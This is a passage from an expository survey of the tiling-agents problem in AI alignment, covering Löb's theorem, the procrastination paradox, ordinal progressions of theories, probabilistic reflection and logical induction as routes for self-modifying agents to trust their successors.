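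No natural numbers satisfy all these equations, because κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on would decrease forever. But the equations don't contradict one another, because a proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of them, and any finite number of them have a solution. If a proof used only the first ten, for example, we could set κ₁ = 10, κ₂ = 9 and so on down to κ₁₁ = 0. A nonstandard number system, which contains additional "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones, can satisfy the whole list. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number.

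Weaver's safety result is that a false sentence can't be provably assertible once, twice or any other ordinary number of times. But κ₁ can't be an ordinary number, so the result doesn't cover what the first agent proves.

Weaver finds a "nonstandard flavor" in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions too, and thinks this is probably unavoidable unless someone changes the problem fundamentally. There is good reason to agree. In Fallenstein's story about the mathematicians, something must decrease from each link of a chain of trust to the next. If the theory stays the same, a number has to decrease instead, and no ordinary natural number can decrease forever. But a modest change to the problem, in what the parent has to prove, yields an endless chain without nonstandard numbers.

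### A successor that is no closer to losing

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, by cousin_it, describes such a change using a simple game. A program X must answer either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y, whose source code it can read, as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those programs accept, and so on. Otherwise it loses. X can consult an imaginary device that reports whether PA proves a given sentence.

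Some programs win easily, such as one that accepts chocolate and refuses all successors, or one that accepts only exact copies of itself as successors. A more flexible program accepts a successor if Peano arithmetic proves that the successor wins, but it can't accept itself because of the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose we weaken the requirement so that X accepts Y if PA proves "if X wins, then Y wins". X then accepts itself, but it also accepts every program that loses. A winner accepts only winners, so for any program Y, PA proves that if X accepts Y and X wins, then Y wins. If PA also proved that X accepts Y, it would therefore prove "if X wins, then Y wins", and X would accept Y. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves that X accepts Y.

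The successful rule counts the steps in which a program can lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts chocolate. It also accepts Y if PA proves that for every n, if X can't lose within n steps, then Y can't either.

This rule blocks the Löbian shortcut because it requires the same number of steps for both programs. From X accepting Y, PA can prove only that if X can't lose within n + 1 steps, then Y can't lose within n.

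X accepts itself, because no program can lose in fewer steps than itself. It also accepts modified versions of itself and every program that PA proves to be a winner. A short induction proves that X wins.

1. X says yes to chocolate, so it can't lose in one step.
2. PA is sound, so no successor that X accepts can lose in one step either.
3. Therefore X can't lose within two steps.
4. By the rule again, its successors can't lose within two steps, so X can't lose within three, and so on.

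A reader objected that X would apparently have to accept a Y that runs X to completion and then refuses the chocolate, since Y would always take more steps of computation than X. But the rule counts successors, not steps of computation, and this Y loses in one step. Another reader, Wei, proposed that X accept Y if PA proves that Y always says yes to chocolate and accepts only successors that X would accept. cousin_it found a program that passes the first rule and fails Wei's, so the two rules are not equivalent.

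X proves only that its successor is no closer to losing than X is, and doesn't try to prove that either of them wins. The proof that this condition suffices relies on the soundness of PA, so X's designers can give it but X can't.

*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) changes the chocolate game in a different way. It calls a program good if the program takes the chocolate and accepts only provably good successors. Because the definition requires only that successors be provably good, a program that accepts exactly the successors it can prove good can show that it is good itself. It has to establish only that every successor it accepts has a proof, which is true by construction. If the proofs are sound, every program in the chain takes the chocolate.

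This definition of "good" refers to itself, but only inside "provably", so Gödel's method for self-referential sentences applies. One reader worried that many different properties would fit the definition, so that programs using different ones wouldn't trust each other, but later withdrew the objection because all these properties are provably equivalent by Löb's theorem.

The new program accepts the original proof-seeking program and every successor that program accepted. It still rejects some reasonable successors, such as one that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, instead of the proof of goodness itself. The post calls the method "brittle" because it works only when the successor looks for proofs in exactly the way its parent is designed to accept, and it doesn't give the program any general trust in its theory.

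### Changing what an agent knows about itself

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) looks for a solution in the logics of knowledge and belief that game theorists, philosophers and computer scientists use to model rational agents. Standard logics of knowledge assume that whatever an agent knows is true, that it knows all the consequences of what it knows, and that it knows every theorem of the logic. They also assume positive introspection, which means that if an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it.

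If such an agent can also think about self-referential sentences, the proof of Löb's theorem works with "the agent knows" in place of □. The agent knows "if I know A, then A" for every A, so by the theorem it knows every A, including false ones. A similar problem affects the standard logic of belief, which assumes that an agent never believes a contradiction.

Ahrenbach responds by giving up positive introspection, so an agent in either of Ahrenbach's two "Löb-safe" logics can know something without knowing that it knows it, and believe something without believing that it believes it. In the stronger logic, an agent can't believe a claim while also believing that it doesn't know the claim. The weaker logic only rules out believing a claim while knowing that one doesn't know it. Neither logic requires an agent to believe that all its beliefs are knowledge, which Ahrenbach considers a realistic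 kind of modesty.

But blocking Löb's theorem doesn't make these logics consistent. Let D be the sentence "the agent doesn't know D". As in the proof of Reinhardt's theorem, D must be true, because otherwise the agent would know something false. The logic can prove D this way, and the agent knows everything the logic proves, so the agent knows D, which contradicts D.

Richard Montague published an argument of this kind in 1963. It doesn't use positive introspection, so it also applies to Ahrenbach's logics. Those logics can avoid the argument only by excluding sentences such as D, but Ahrenbach argues that a logic for humanlike agents must allow such sentences. The argument does not apply to beliefs, because they can be false.

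An agent that reasons with PA and understands its own proofs can't give up introspection, because PA proves the corresponding principle about provability. Weaver's approach avoids Montague's argument by giving up the step from "assertible" to "true".

### The procrastination paradox

An agent that trusts its successor too much can make a different kind of mistake. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step, the agent either presses the button or leaves everything, including its own code, unchanged. The agent reasons as follows.

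1. Suppose I don't press the button now.
2. At the next step, I will either press it or have a proof that it will be pressed even if I wait again.
3. My future self's proofs are correct, so the button will be pressed in either case.
4. Therefore I don't need to press it now.

The agent waits. At the next step it is in the same situation, so it reasons the same way and waits again. No version of the agent ever presses the button, because each one proves that a later one will.

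An agent that reasons with ZFC and doesn't assume its own proofs are correct can't get past the third step. It can't prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox. A design that removes the obstacle has to avoid the paradox in another way.

Several designs bring back the procrastination paradox, in which each agent leaves a button for its successor to press and no agent ever presses it. Weaver's chain doesn't depend on the goal, so each agent could approve the next and leave the button to it. The 2025 method for the chocolate game would also fail if we adapted it to the button. We would call an agent good if it presses the button or hands over to a provably good successor. An agent that always hands over to a copy of itself would then be good if it is provably good. By Löb's theorem,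 it is provably good, even though it never presses the button.

Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't necessarily help. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers agents that consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable behaviour of programs, including programs that consult it. Each agent must press the button if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1, and is otherwise free to press it or not.

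Suppose the oracle gave a probability below 1 that a given agent or a later one would press the button. The probability for the later agents alone would also be below 1, so the given agent would have to press it, which would make the first probability 1 after all. The oracle must therefore always give probability 1. But then no agent has to press the button, and the oracle's answers are consistent with none doing so.

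The paradox does not arise for goals of the form "X never happens", because any failure occurs at a definite step. If the chlorine exceeded the limit at step 1,000, the agent in charge at that step, or an earlier one, would have acted on a proof of something false. If the button is never pressed, or a valve that should close at some point never does, no single step reveals the failure.

Parametric polymorphism uses this difference. "The chlorine never exceeds the limit" is true if, for every number κ, the chlorine stays within the limit for κ steps, so an agent can work with the version that mentions κ. "Someone presses the button at some point" has no such version. The successor's proof lets the agent infer only that someone will press the button if κ is greater than 0. The agent can't prove that κ is greater than 0, so it has no proof that waiting is safe. The rule that counts steps to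 losing also avoids the paradox, but only because the chocolate game has no task that a program could put off.

Fallenstein and Soares extend this solution to agents that care less about later rewards. Suppose pressing the button is worth 1 point at the first step, half a point at the second, a quarter at the third and so on. After three steps without a press, the agent can get at most an eighth of a point, so it has already done worse than if it had pressed at once. In general, if the total reward still available shrinks towards zero, a plan that is worse than the default can be recognised as worse after finitely many steps. The claim that a plan is at least as good as the default then becomes a claim about every step, like "X never happens".

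A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* doubted that the paradox matters in practice, asking whether it could lead to bad actions in any real, finite situation. The commenter also found it hard to expect correct answers to infinite problems. If the universe is finite, or the first agent sets a number that must decrease with each handover, the agents can't pass the task on forever. One tentative explanation in the discussion for why the paradox might still matter was that people see at once that waiting will never get the button pressed, however much time they have. A theory that misses this hasn't captured how people reason, which makes it harder to be confident in an AI that relies on the theory.

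Fallenstein suggested requiring that sufficiently late actions make only a small difference to how good the outcome is. This would rule out the goal of pressing the button at some point, no matter when. But the requirement may also exclude goals that people have, since it implies that a wonderful civilisation that lasted long enough and then died out would be almost as good as one that lasted forever.

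## Approving a successor with a stronger theory

The designs that avoid the Löbian obstacle give each successor a theory at most as strong as its parent's. A chain that rises in logical strength needs something besides proof, because an agent with the theory T can't prove that T is sound, let alone that a stronger theory is. But the agent might accept T's soundness without proof, since it already acts on whatever T proves. Its designers could write this acceptance into its rule by permitting an agent that uses T to build a successor that uses T+1, which is T plus the statement that T is sound. The successor may then build an agent that uses T+2, and so on up the same tower of theories that agents have to descend when they act only on proofs.

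If T is sound, every level above it is sound too, so this permission never introduces an error. The agent can't prove this, and approves the successor only because its rule allows it.

### The first steps up from PA

An agent that moves from PA to PA+1 can prove that PA is consistent and that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. PA could already prove individual cases of both statements, but not the general statements themselves.

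PA+1 also gains stronger induction. PA can prove induction along each ordinal below ε₀, which is the first ordinal above ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. PA can't prove induction along ε₀ itself, but it can prove that it has a proof for each smaller ordinal. From this, PA+1 can prove that induction holds along all of them, which amounts to induction along ε₀. The methods that extend induction in PA from ω to each ordinal below ε₀ then extend it in PA+1 from ε₀ to each ordinal below ε₁, the next ordinal α for which ω^α = α. In the same way, PA+2 can prove induction along ε₁, and PA+3 can prove it along ε₂.

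*Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* measures how strength grows along a closely related sequence of theories. The sequence starts with ACA₀, which adds sets of numbers to PA, and each step adds the statement that all Π¹₁ theorems of the earlier theories are true. After α steps, the ordinal that measures the theory's strength is ε_α, so ten steps raise it from ε₀ to ε₁₀, and ω steps raise it to ε_ω.

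### Continuing at ω

An agent cannot reach PA+ω, which contains all the finite levels, in any finite number of steps. To get there, someone has to notice that an agent could use the permission any number of times, and allow a successor to use every level the agent could reach this way. PA+ω adds no new risk, because a proof in it uses only finitely many axioms, so every theorem already belongs to some finite level.

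The difficulty begins at PA+ω+1. Its new axioms are about what PA+ω proves, so they have to refer to PA+ω through a program that lists PA+ω's axioms. Many programs list the same axioms, and PA can't always prove that they do. As Walsh points out, "PA+ω+1" therefore doesn't identify a theory until someone chooses a program.

Logicians make this choice with ordinal notations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory* describes Stephen Kleene's standard system, which uses numbers where Alexander's work uses programs. The number 0 stands for the ordinal 0. If a stands for an ordinal, 2^a stands for the next one. If the program with code e lists notations for larger and larger ordinals, 3·5^e stands for the smallest ordinal above them all. Every notation determines a theory, but two notations for the same ordinal can determine theories with different theorems.

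### Turing's completeness theorem

Alan Turing studied these sequences in his Princeton dissertation, published in 1939, and called them ordinal logics. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can list exactly the truths of arithmetic. Turing hoped that recognising which notations stand for ordinals would be the only task in these logics that no program could perform.

The main result seems to fulfil this hope. For every true Π₁ sentence, there is a notation for ω+1 whose theory proves it, even if each step adds only the consistency of the theory below. An agent at the water plant could apparently learn any universal truth about its machinery by going just past the finite levels.

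The proof relies on a trick that is easiest to see in a simplified form. *Progressions of theories* (Franzen 2003) describes one. Suppose the overflow valve never opens, but PA can't prove this. A program lists the axioms of PA while simulating the plant, and adds the axiom 0 = 1 if the valve ever opens. Since the valve never opens, the program lists exactly the axioms of PA. But the claim that the listed theory is consistent implies that the valve never opens. An agent that adds this claim to PA can therefore prove that the valve stays shut, even though it has added only the consistency of PA, described in an odd way.

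Turing's sequences start from an ordinary description of PA, so an odd description can first appear at ω. Turing's proof uses a program that lists theories. Let U be the theory that combines everything on the list, and let U⁺ be the next level up, which contains the axiom "U is consistent". The nth theory on the list is PA+n if the valve stays shut for the first n steps, and U⁺ otherwise. Gödel's method for self-reference allows the program to refer to its own list. U⁺ can then prove that the valve never opens.

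1. Suppose the valve opens at some step. From then on, every theory on the list is U⁺.
2. U contains every theory on the list, so U contains U⁺.
3. U⁺ proves that U is consistent, so U proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, U is inconsistent.
5. But U is consistent, by the axiom of U⁺. So the valve never opens.

If the valve really never opens, the list is PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on. Then U is PA+ω, and U⁺ is a legitimate version of PA+ω+1. The proof doesn't use the infinitely many soundness axioms that the agent collected.

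This helps the agent very little, because to know that the program's list climbs through the finite levels, it has to know that the valve never opens, which is what it wanted to find out. If it guesses that the valve never opens and is wrong, U⁺ is inconsistent and its successor can prove that any action is safe. Turing recognised this and called the theorem "of no value". For example, it shows that some notation yields a proof of Fermat's last theorem if Fermat's last theorem is true, but anyone who accepts the notation has already assumed that it is true.

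### Feferman's theorem

Turing also wanted to reach the true Π₂ sentences, such as "for every number the operator enters, the program stops". To do this, he added "if T proves A, then A" to a theory T separately for individual sentences A. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that such steps can't reach every true Π₂ sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* gives a short proof. If T doesn't prove A, the new axiom follows from the true Π₁ sentence "T does not prove A". If T does prove A, the axiom follows from A, which the agent already has. So everything the agent can reach follows from PA and the true Π₁ sentences, and these don't imply every true Π₂ sentence.

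The steps from T to T+1 are stronger because their axioms cover all the values of a variable at once. Feferman proved that, with these steps, every true sentence of arithmetic has a notation whose theory proves it. His proof is notoriously difficult, but *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives a much simpler one that combines three facts.

- For every sentence F of arithmetic, one can write a program that computes an ordering of numbers, such that ACA₀ proves that F is true exactly when the ordering has no infinite descent.
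- An agent that climbs just past the end of this ordering can prove induction along it.
- PA together with this induction proves F.

The reasoning is circular because the climb is legitimate only if the ordering has no infinite descent, a condition equivalent to F. If F is false, the agent can follow the same instructions and still end up with a theory that proves F.

The climb can be short. Pakhomov and colleagues show that each true Π₃ sentence can be proved using some ordering of length ω+1, and each true Π₅ sentence using one of length ω²+1. They regard Feferman's theorem as a negative result because it means the length of the climb doesn't measure how hard a sentence is to prove. Length is informative only if the agent keeps to natural notations, which are as hard to define as natural theories.

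Fixing one path through the notations in advance doesn't solve the problem. Some paths yield every truth of arithmetic, but identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths of arithmetic, as Walsh explains. Feferman and Clifford Spector proved that other paths go through every ordinal that has a notation and still miss some true Π₁ sentences, according to a message in the same exchange on *Progressions of theories*.

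### Climbing only to ordinals already proved

An agent that guesses its notations isn't verifying anything. In 1960 the logician Georg Kreisel proposed a stricter rule, under which an agent may move up to a notation only after proving, in a theory it has already reached, that the notation stands for an ordinal. Feferman (1998), in *Ordinal logics*, calls this rule a "boot-strap" condition. Logicians call the resulting sequences autonomous progressions.

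The rule makes Turing's trick useless. If the valve ever opens, the special notation for ω doesn't stand for any ordinal, so an agent that proved the notation valid could already prove that the valve never opens.

How far an agent can get under this rule depends on where it starts. Kreisel studied one progression meant to capture finitism, the view that mathematics should reason only about finite objects and never treat infinite collections as complete. Its limit is ε₀, the ordinal of PA. Another progression was meant to capture predicativism, which Henri Poincaré, Bertrand Russell and Hermann Weyl developed early in the twentieth century. Predicativists accept the natural numbers but reject any definition of a set of numbers that refers to all sets of numbers, since these include the set being defined.

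In 1964, Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently found that the limit of the predicative progression is an ordinal called Γ₀ (gamma-zero). We can describe it with a sequence of functions named after the mathematician Oswald Veblen. The first, φ₀, takes β to ω^β. The next, φ₁, lists the ordinals that φ₀ leaves unchanged, which are ε₀, ε₁, ε₂ and so on. Then φ₂ lists the ordinals that φ₁ leaves unchanged, starting with the smallest α for which ε_α = α. The sequence continues in this way through the infinite ordinals.

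An agent that has reached ε₀ can prove that a notation for φ_ε₀(0) stands for an ordinal. It may then climb to that ordinal, γ, and prove the same of a notation for φ_γ(0). Γ₀ is the first ordinal above all those it reaches by repeating this step.

Feferman's theorem about this limit bounds chains of agents. Suppose the first agent starts with a theory such as ACA₀, and each agent may give its successor a higher level only after proving that the level's notation stands for an ordinal. For every ordinal below Γ₀, some chain reaches it after finitely many successors, but no chain reaches Γ₀. So a chain can go on forever, with every successor stronger than its parent, while all its levels stay below Γ₀.

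This ceiling doesn't apply to all agents. ZFC easily proves that Γ₀ is an ordinal, so an agent that starts with ZFC is already above the ceiling. The agents in these chains also don't fully verify their successors. They prove that a notation stands for an ordinal, and their rule then allows them to trust the theory at that level, even though they can't prove that theory sound.

### Weaver's dispute

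Nik Weaver, who also designed the agents that reason with assertible sentences, argues that Γ₀ has nothing to do with predicativism. Weaver disputes the claim that the calculation describes what a predicativist could come to accept, not the calculation itself.

One objection is that the agent should be able to go further. It uses the same argument to get from each ordinal in the sequence to the next. If it understands induction, it should therefore conclude that every ordinal in the sequence has a proper notation, which takes it to Γ₀ at once. Weaver's *Predicativity beyond Γ₀* credits William Howard with an earlier version of this point. Defenders of the limit have to say that the agent would accept every instance of a principle but could never accept the principle itself. Weaver's *Is set theory indispensable?* (2009) calls the criticism decisive.

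The other objection is that the agent shouldn't have been able to get even this far. When it proves that a notation stands for an ordinal, it proves that induction along the notation works for every *set* of numbers. But to trust the theory at that level, it has to use induction on the *property* "the theory at this level is sound". Most mathematicians would justify this by forming the set of all levels that have the property. In *Predicative well-ordering*, Weaver (2018) points out that predicativists can't do this, because they don't accept that every property defines a set.

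Weaver proposes another route using a hierarchy of truth predicates, each applying to sentences that contain only earlier truth predicates. It leads past Γ₀ to a much larger ordinal, the small Veblen ordinal. This is a minority view. Weaver reports that a prominent logician replied that "everyone agrees" with the analysis of Feferman and Schütte. Feferman's position is less clear, since he acknowledged in a 1979 paper that proving an ordering well-founded seems to justify the climb only by impredicative means.

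The first objection matters more for a chain of agents. It applies to any attempt to describe the limits of a rational agent. If we can show that the agent would accept every statement on a list, the agent should be able to see this too, and then accept that the whole list is consistent. But the agent can't reason this way about a complete description of itself. By Reinhardt's theorem, a truthful agent with basic arithmetic can't know both which program lists its knowledge and that everything on the list is true. An agent that makes Weaver's inference has a stronger rule than Kreisel's, and its chain has a higher limit.

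### Does accepting a theory commit an agent to its soundness?

Permitting the move from T to T+1 seems less risky if anyone who accepts T is already committed to its soundness, a claim philosophers call the implicit commitment thesis. Feferman, its most influential advocate, argued that the sequence T, T+1, T+2 and so on makes explicit what a person takes for granted in accepting T. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) uses a weaker version, in which accepting a theory commits a person only to its consistency, as a reason for adding "PA is consistent" to PA.

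It seems odd to accept every theorem of PA and also suspect that some are false. But the philosopher Walter Dean objected in 2015 that the thesis would rule out some coherent positions. A finitist may accept a weak theory because each of its proofs meets a strict standard. The claim that all its theorems are true may not meet that standard. If the finitist had to accept that claim anyway, along with everything that follows at the next level, finitism would be untenable. Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza replied in 2019 that accepting a theory always commits one to the truth of its axioms, but whether it also commits one to reflection principles depends on one's reasons for accepting it.

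*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (Łełyk and Nicolai, 2023) later derived the full commitment from two weak principles. Under the first, if one can efficiently convert every proof in one theory into a proof in another, then accepting the second theory brings all the commitments of the first. Under the second, accepting a theory commits one to "A(n) for every n" if a very weak theory proves that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all axioms of the accepted theory. Neither principle need add any strength to PA by itself, but together they imply the soundness of T.

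1. For each pair of numbers p and n, take the sentence "if p codes a proof in T of A(n), then A(n)".
2. T proves every one of these sentences. If p doesn't code such a proof, a calculation shows this. If it does, T proves A(n).
3. Add all these sentences to T as axioms. The new theory has the same theorems as T, and one can efficiently convert its proofs into proofs in T.
4. By the principle about axioms, accepting the new theory commits one to the general claim: for all p and n, if p codes a proof in T of A(n), then A(n).
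5. By the principle about converting proofs, accepting T brings the same commitment.

Łełyk and Nicolai also extend the argument to repeated commitments, which lead up the levels beyond T+1.

This argument doesn't settle the dispute, because a critic can reject one of its principles. Together, the principles allow a person to pass from "T proves each case" to the general claim, which an agent that reasons in T can't do. Dean's finitist would object to this step. Still, the argument shows where a critic must disagree, and it states precisely what designers assume when they let an agent approve a successor with a stronger theory.

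### When the first theory is wrong

Even if the thesis is correct, a commitment is only as good as the theory it comes from. Suppose the first agent uses PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". This theory is consistent, but it proves itself inconsistent. The successor's theory adds that whatever the first theory proves is true, so it includes "if the first theory proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". The successor can already prove that the first theory proves 0 = 1, so it proves 0 = 1, and then everything else. If the first agent was wrong about a few pumps, its successor can now prove that it is safe to empty the chlorine tank into the drinking water.

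A contradiction is easy to detect if someone is looking for one, but other errors can survive every step. Suppose the first agent uses D, which is PA plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", and suppose that ZFC is in fact consistent. Then D, D+1, D+2 and all the later finite levels are consistent too. This is because ZFC plus the same false axiom is consistent, by Gödel's second theorem. That theory proves that PA is sound, and it includes the extra axiom of D, so it proves that D and every level built on it are sound. A contradiction in any of these levels would therefore produce a contradiction in ZFC plus the axiom.

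If a pump is set to run until a program finds a contradiction in ZFC, every agent in this chain expects it to stop. The chain also acquires new false beliefs. D+1 proves that every existential theorem of D is true, which D itself can't prove. The claim is false, because "some number codes a contradiction in ZFC" is one of those theorems. D+2 then proves the same false claim about D+1. Each agent is stronger than its parent and, by its own standards, has more reason to trust the original mistake. Later agents never correct it, because no step compares the theory with anything outside it.

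### Where new strength can come from

Designers can let a chain reach stronger theories by giving its agents a rule that permits steps they can't prove safe. But a fixed rule limits how strong those theories can become. If the agents are programs and receive nothing from outside, another program can list everything they will ever prove by following all the steps the rule permits. If the starting theory is sound and the rule preserves soundness, everything on the list is true, so the listed sentences are the axioms of a consistent theory. By Gödel's second theorem, that theory doesn't prove its own consistency, so no agent in the chain proves that theory's consistency either. Γ₀ is the limit for one particular starting theory and rule, but every choice of theory and rule has a limit of this kind.

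To rise above it, the agents need a truth their rule could never have produced. A mathematician might tell one of them that a certain notation stands for an ordinal, or an agent might build a child with an independent agent that knows different things. Turing's theorem means the right notation could convey any universal truth about the plant. But anyone able to certify that notation could just as well tell the agent directly that the valve never opens, and the agent would have to trust its source either way.

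## Trust based on probability instead of proof

Agents that approve successors because of a rule or an outside source accept some risk without measuring it. An agent that reasons with probabilities can estimate the risk and choose the successor with the highest expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. It doesn't have to prove that everything the successor concludes is true, and can approve a successor that will probably make a few mistakes.

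### What proofs about the world depend on

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues that agents give up little certainty by making this change, because their proofs about the world were never certain. The agent at the water plant knows the plant only through its sensors. To predict tomorrow's chlorine level from past readings, it needs a prior, meaning the probabilities it assigned, before seeing any readings, to different ways the plant might work. Agents with different priors can draw different conclusions from the same readings. The agent also has to assume that its memory of the readings is intact.

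Hibbard calls such assumptions arbitrary and concludes that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. (Proofs in pure mathematics don't have this weakness.) Designers should therefore estimate the probability that an AI will fail and make it as small as they can.

Proof can't make an agent surer of its premises, but it still removes the risk of a mistake in reasoning from them. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that its sensors and memory work, and proves that if they do, the successor is safe. It can then be at least 99% sure that the successor is safe. If it relied instead on an estimate that is wrong 5% of the time even when its sensors and memory work, its confidence would drop to about 94%.

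Hibbard also doubts that agents need theories such as PA to reason about the world. Hibbard estimates that the universe can have at most 2^(10^124) different states over the next trillion years. A theory about finitely many objects can settle every statement by checking all the cases, so it is consistent, and Hibbard could find no version of Gödel's theorems that applies to it. No agent could check that many cases, though, and Hibbard accepts that a real agent would have to search for shorter proofs and would sometimes fail to find them.

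### Probabilities that describe themselves

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász looked for a logic that could trust itself by using probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that the language of arithmetic can't define its own truth. A language may still be able to describe its own probabilities.

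Their logic gives every sentence A a probability P(A). The probabilities have to be coherent, which means that theorems get probability 1 and that P(A) is always the sum of P(A and B) and P(A and not B). The language also contains a symbol for P, so sentences can be about probabilities. The reflection condition requires, for every sentence A and all fractions a and b:

If a < P(A) < b, then P(a < P("A") < b) = 1.

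For example, if P gives "the valve will close" a probability of 0.8, it must be certain that this probability is between 0.79 and 0.81, and also that it is between 0.7999 and 0.8001. It needn't be certain that the probability is exactly 0.8.

This small imprecision avoids the liar paradox. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) considers a sentence G that means "P gives this sentence a probability below 0.3".

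1. If P(G) is below 0.3, then by the reflection condition P is certain that it is. P is then certain of G, so P(G) is 1, which is a contradiction.
2. If P(G) is above 0.3, P is certain of that too. P is then certain that G is false, so P(G) is 0, which is also a contradiction.
3. So P(G) is exactly 0.3.

If P had to assign probability 1 to this exact value, it would also assign probability 1 to G being false, and P(G) would again be 0. The weaker condition only requires P to assign probability 1 to the value being within any positive margin of 0.3, however small. P can then assign 30% probability to the value being very slightly below 0.3 and 70% to its being 0.3 or very slightly above.

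The four researchers proved that for any consistent starting theory, some coherent P satisfies the condition and gives the theory's axioms probability 1. For each candidate P, they took the set of all coherent assignments that give probability 1 to the right intervals for P's values. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some P belongs to its own set, which means it gives probability 1 to the right intervals for its own values.

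### Why this didn't produce an agent

The proof shows that a suitable P exists but not how to compute it. Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle would remain unresolved until someone had a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it.

Another difficulty arises when an agent uses P to approve a successor with the same P. We can see from outside that P satisfies the reflection condition. The agent would want to believe this itself. But *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that P assigns probability 0 to the claim, R, that P is coherent and satisfies the condition. We can see why by changing the number in G from 0.3 to 0.99.

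1. By the earlier argument, P(G) is exactly 0.99.
2. The logic can carry out that argument too, starting from R. So if R is true, the probability of G is exactly 0.99, and G is false because it says the probability is lower.
3. R and G therefore can't both be true, so P(R) is at most 0.01.
4. The same argument works for 0.999, 0.9999 and so on, so P(R) is 0.

The post's researchers had hoped that a logic could assign a small positive probability to its own reflection principle, and that repeatedly assuming the principle would then increase the logic's self-trust. This method doesn't work for a claim with probability 0.

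Agents that use P can also make bad decisions. In an example from the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, G has the number 0.1, so its probability is 0.1. Action A earns 10 points if G is false and nothing if G is true, while action B always earns 5. The agent should choose A, which is worth 9 points on average. But P may assign probability 1 to the agent choosing B. The probability of G given A then depends on the ratio of two vanishingly small probabilities, which the reflection condition doesn't control. P may therefore predict that G would probably be true if the agent chose A. That prediction makes A appear to be worth less than 5 points, so the agent chooses B, as P predicted.

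The procrastination paradox, in which every agent leaves a task to a later one, also recurs in probabilistic logic. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) mentions a technical report by Fallenstein on this problem, and *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reports that Christiano's logic fails in much the same way as agents with reflective oracles.

This failure fits with the proof in *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* that a reflective P gives all its probability to worlds with nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number. In such a world, someone could press the button at a nonstandard step, which no actual agent ever reaches. P can therefore be certain that someone presses the button while being certain, for each ordinary step, that nobody presses it then.

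### Trusting one's later beliefs

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a computable alternative called logical induction. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day as a slow theorem prover produces new proofs. The probabilities act as prices in a betting market, and no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

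Logical induction only requires that beliefs not be easy to exploit. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) explain in *Understanding Trust* why the standard is so modest. Probability theorists usually call beliefs irrational if a bookmaker could use them to win money for certain. But a bookmaker who already knew every consequence of the axioms could beat anyone still working them out.

A logical inductor learns to trust its later beliefs. Let Pₙ(A) be the probability it gives to A on day n, and let m be a later day computed from n, such as 2n. Roughly,

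Pₙ(A | Pₘ(A) > p) ≳ p.

The left side is the probability the reasoner gives to A on day n, given that it will give A a probability above p on day m. The symbol ≳ means that this probability can fall below p only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. Suppose the reasoner learns that it will later consider it more than 90% likely that a certain program keeps the overflow valve shut. It should then already consider this at least about 90% likely, even though it hasn't done the later calculations.

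The exact statement blurs the cutoff at p:

Eₙ[1(A) × I(Pₘ(A) > p)] ≳ p × Eₙ[I(Pₘ(A) > p)].

Here Eₙ is the expected value on day n, and 1(A) is 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. The function I rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later probability goes from p to slightly above p. Both A and p may change from day to day. As in the reflection condition, a little imprecision keeps liar sentences from causing a contradiction.

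Although an agent that uses Peano arithmetic can't prove in general that if it proves A, then A is true, a logical inductor can trust its future probabilities in a similar way. But this guarantee holds only in the long run. A reasoner whose beliefs were all replaced with nonsense on day 23 would still count as a logical inductor if it recovered afterwards, so the guarantee gives no assurance to an agent that has to approve a successor that day.

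### From trusted beliefs to trusted actions

Trusting one's later beliefs differs from trusting one's later choices, but a researcher writing as Diffractor, whose work appears on LessWrong's *tiling agents* page, described a limited result that connects the two. It applies to an agent that chooses between two actions each day and whose goal depends little on sufficiently late actions. For any fixed number of days, the agent learns to expect its own choices to serve its goal at least as well as any plan an efficient program could produce in advance.

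The proof converts the rival plan into a list of specific actions. It therefore fails if the rival's actions depend on its observations or on the agent's future beliefs. A useful successor's actions would depend on both, so the result covers only rivals that are too simple to be interesting.

The agent also gets no evidence about actions it never takes. If it wrongly believes that a change to its code would be disastrous, it won't make the change and will never discover the mistake. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the agent's estimates would still be accurate if its recent actions had been different.

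Extending the result to longer and longer periods is also difficult. Diffractor compares the agent to someone who could reach a distant island by swimming steadily, but stays on shore for fear of giving up halfway. The swimmer might be almost certain to keep going at each stroke, but as the island moves further away, reaching it takes more strokes, and the small doubts about them can add up.

### An agent with no wish to change itself

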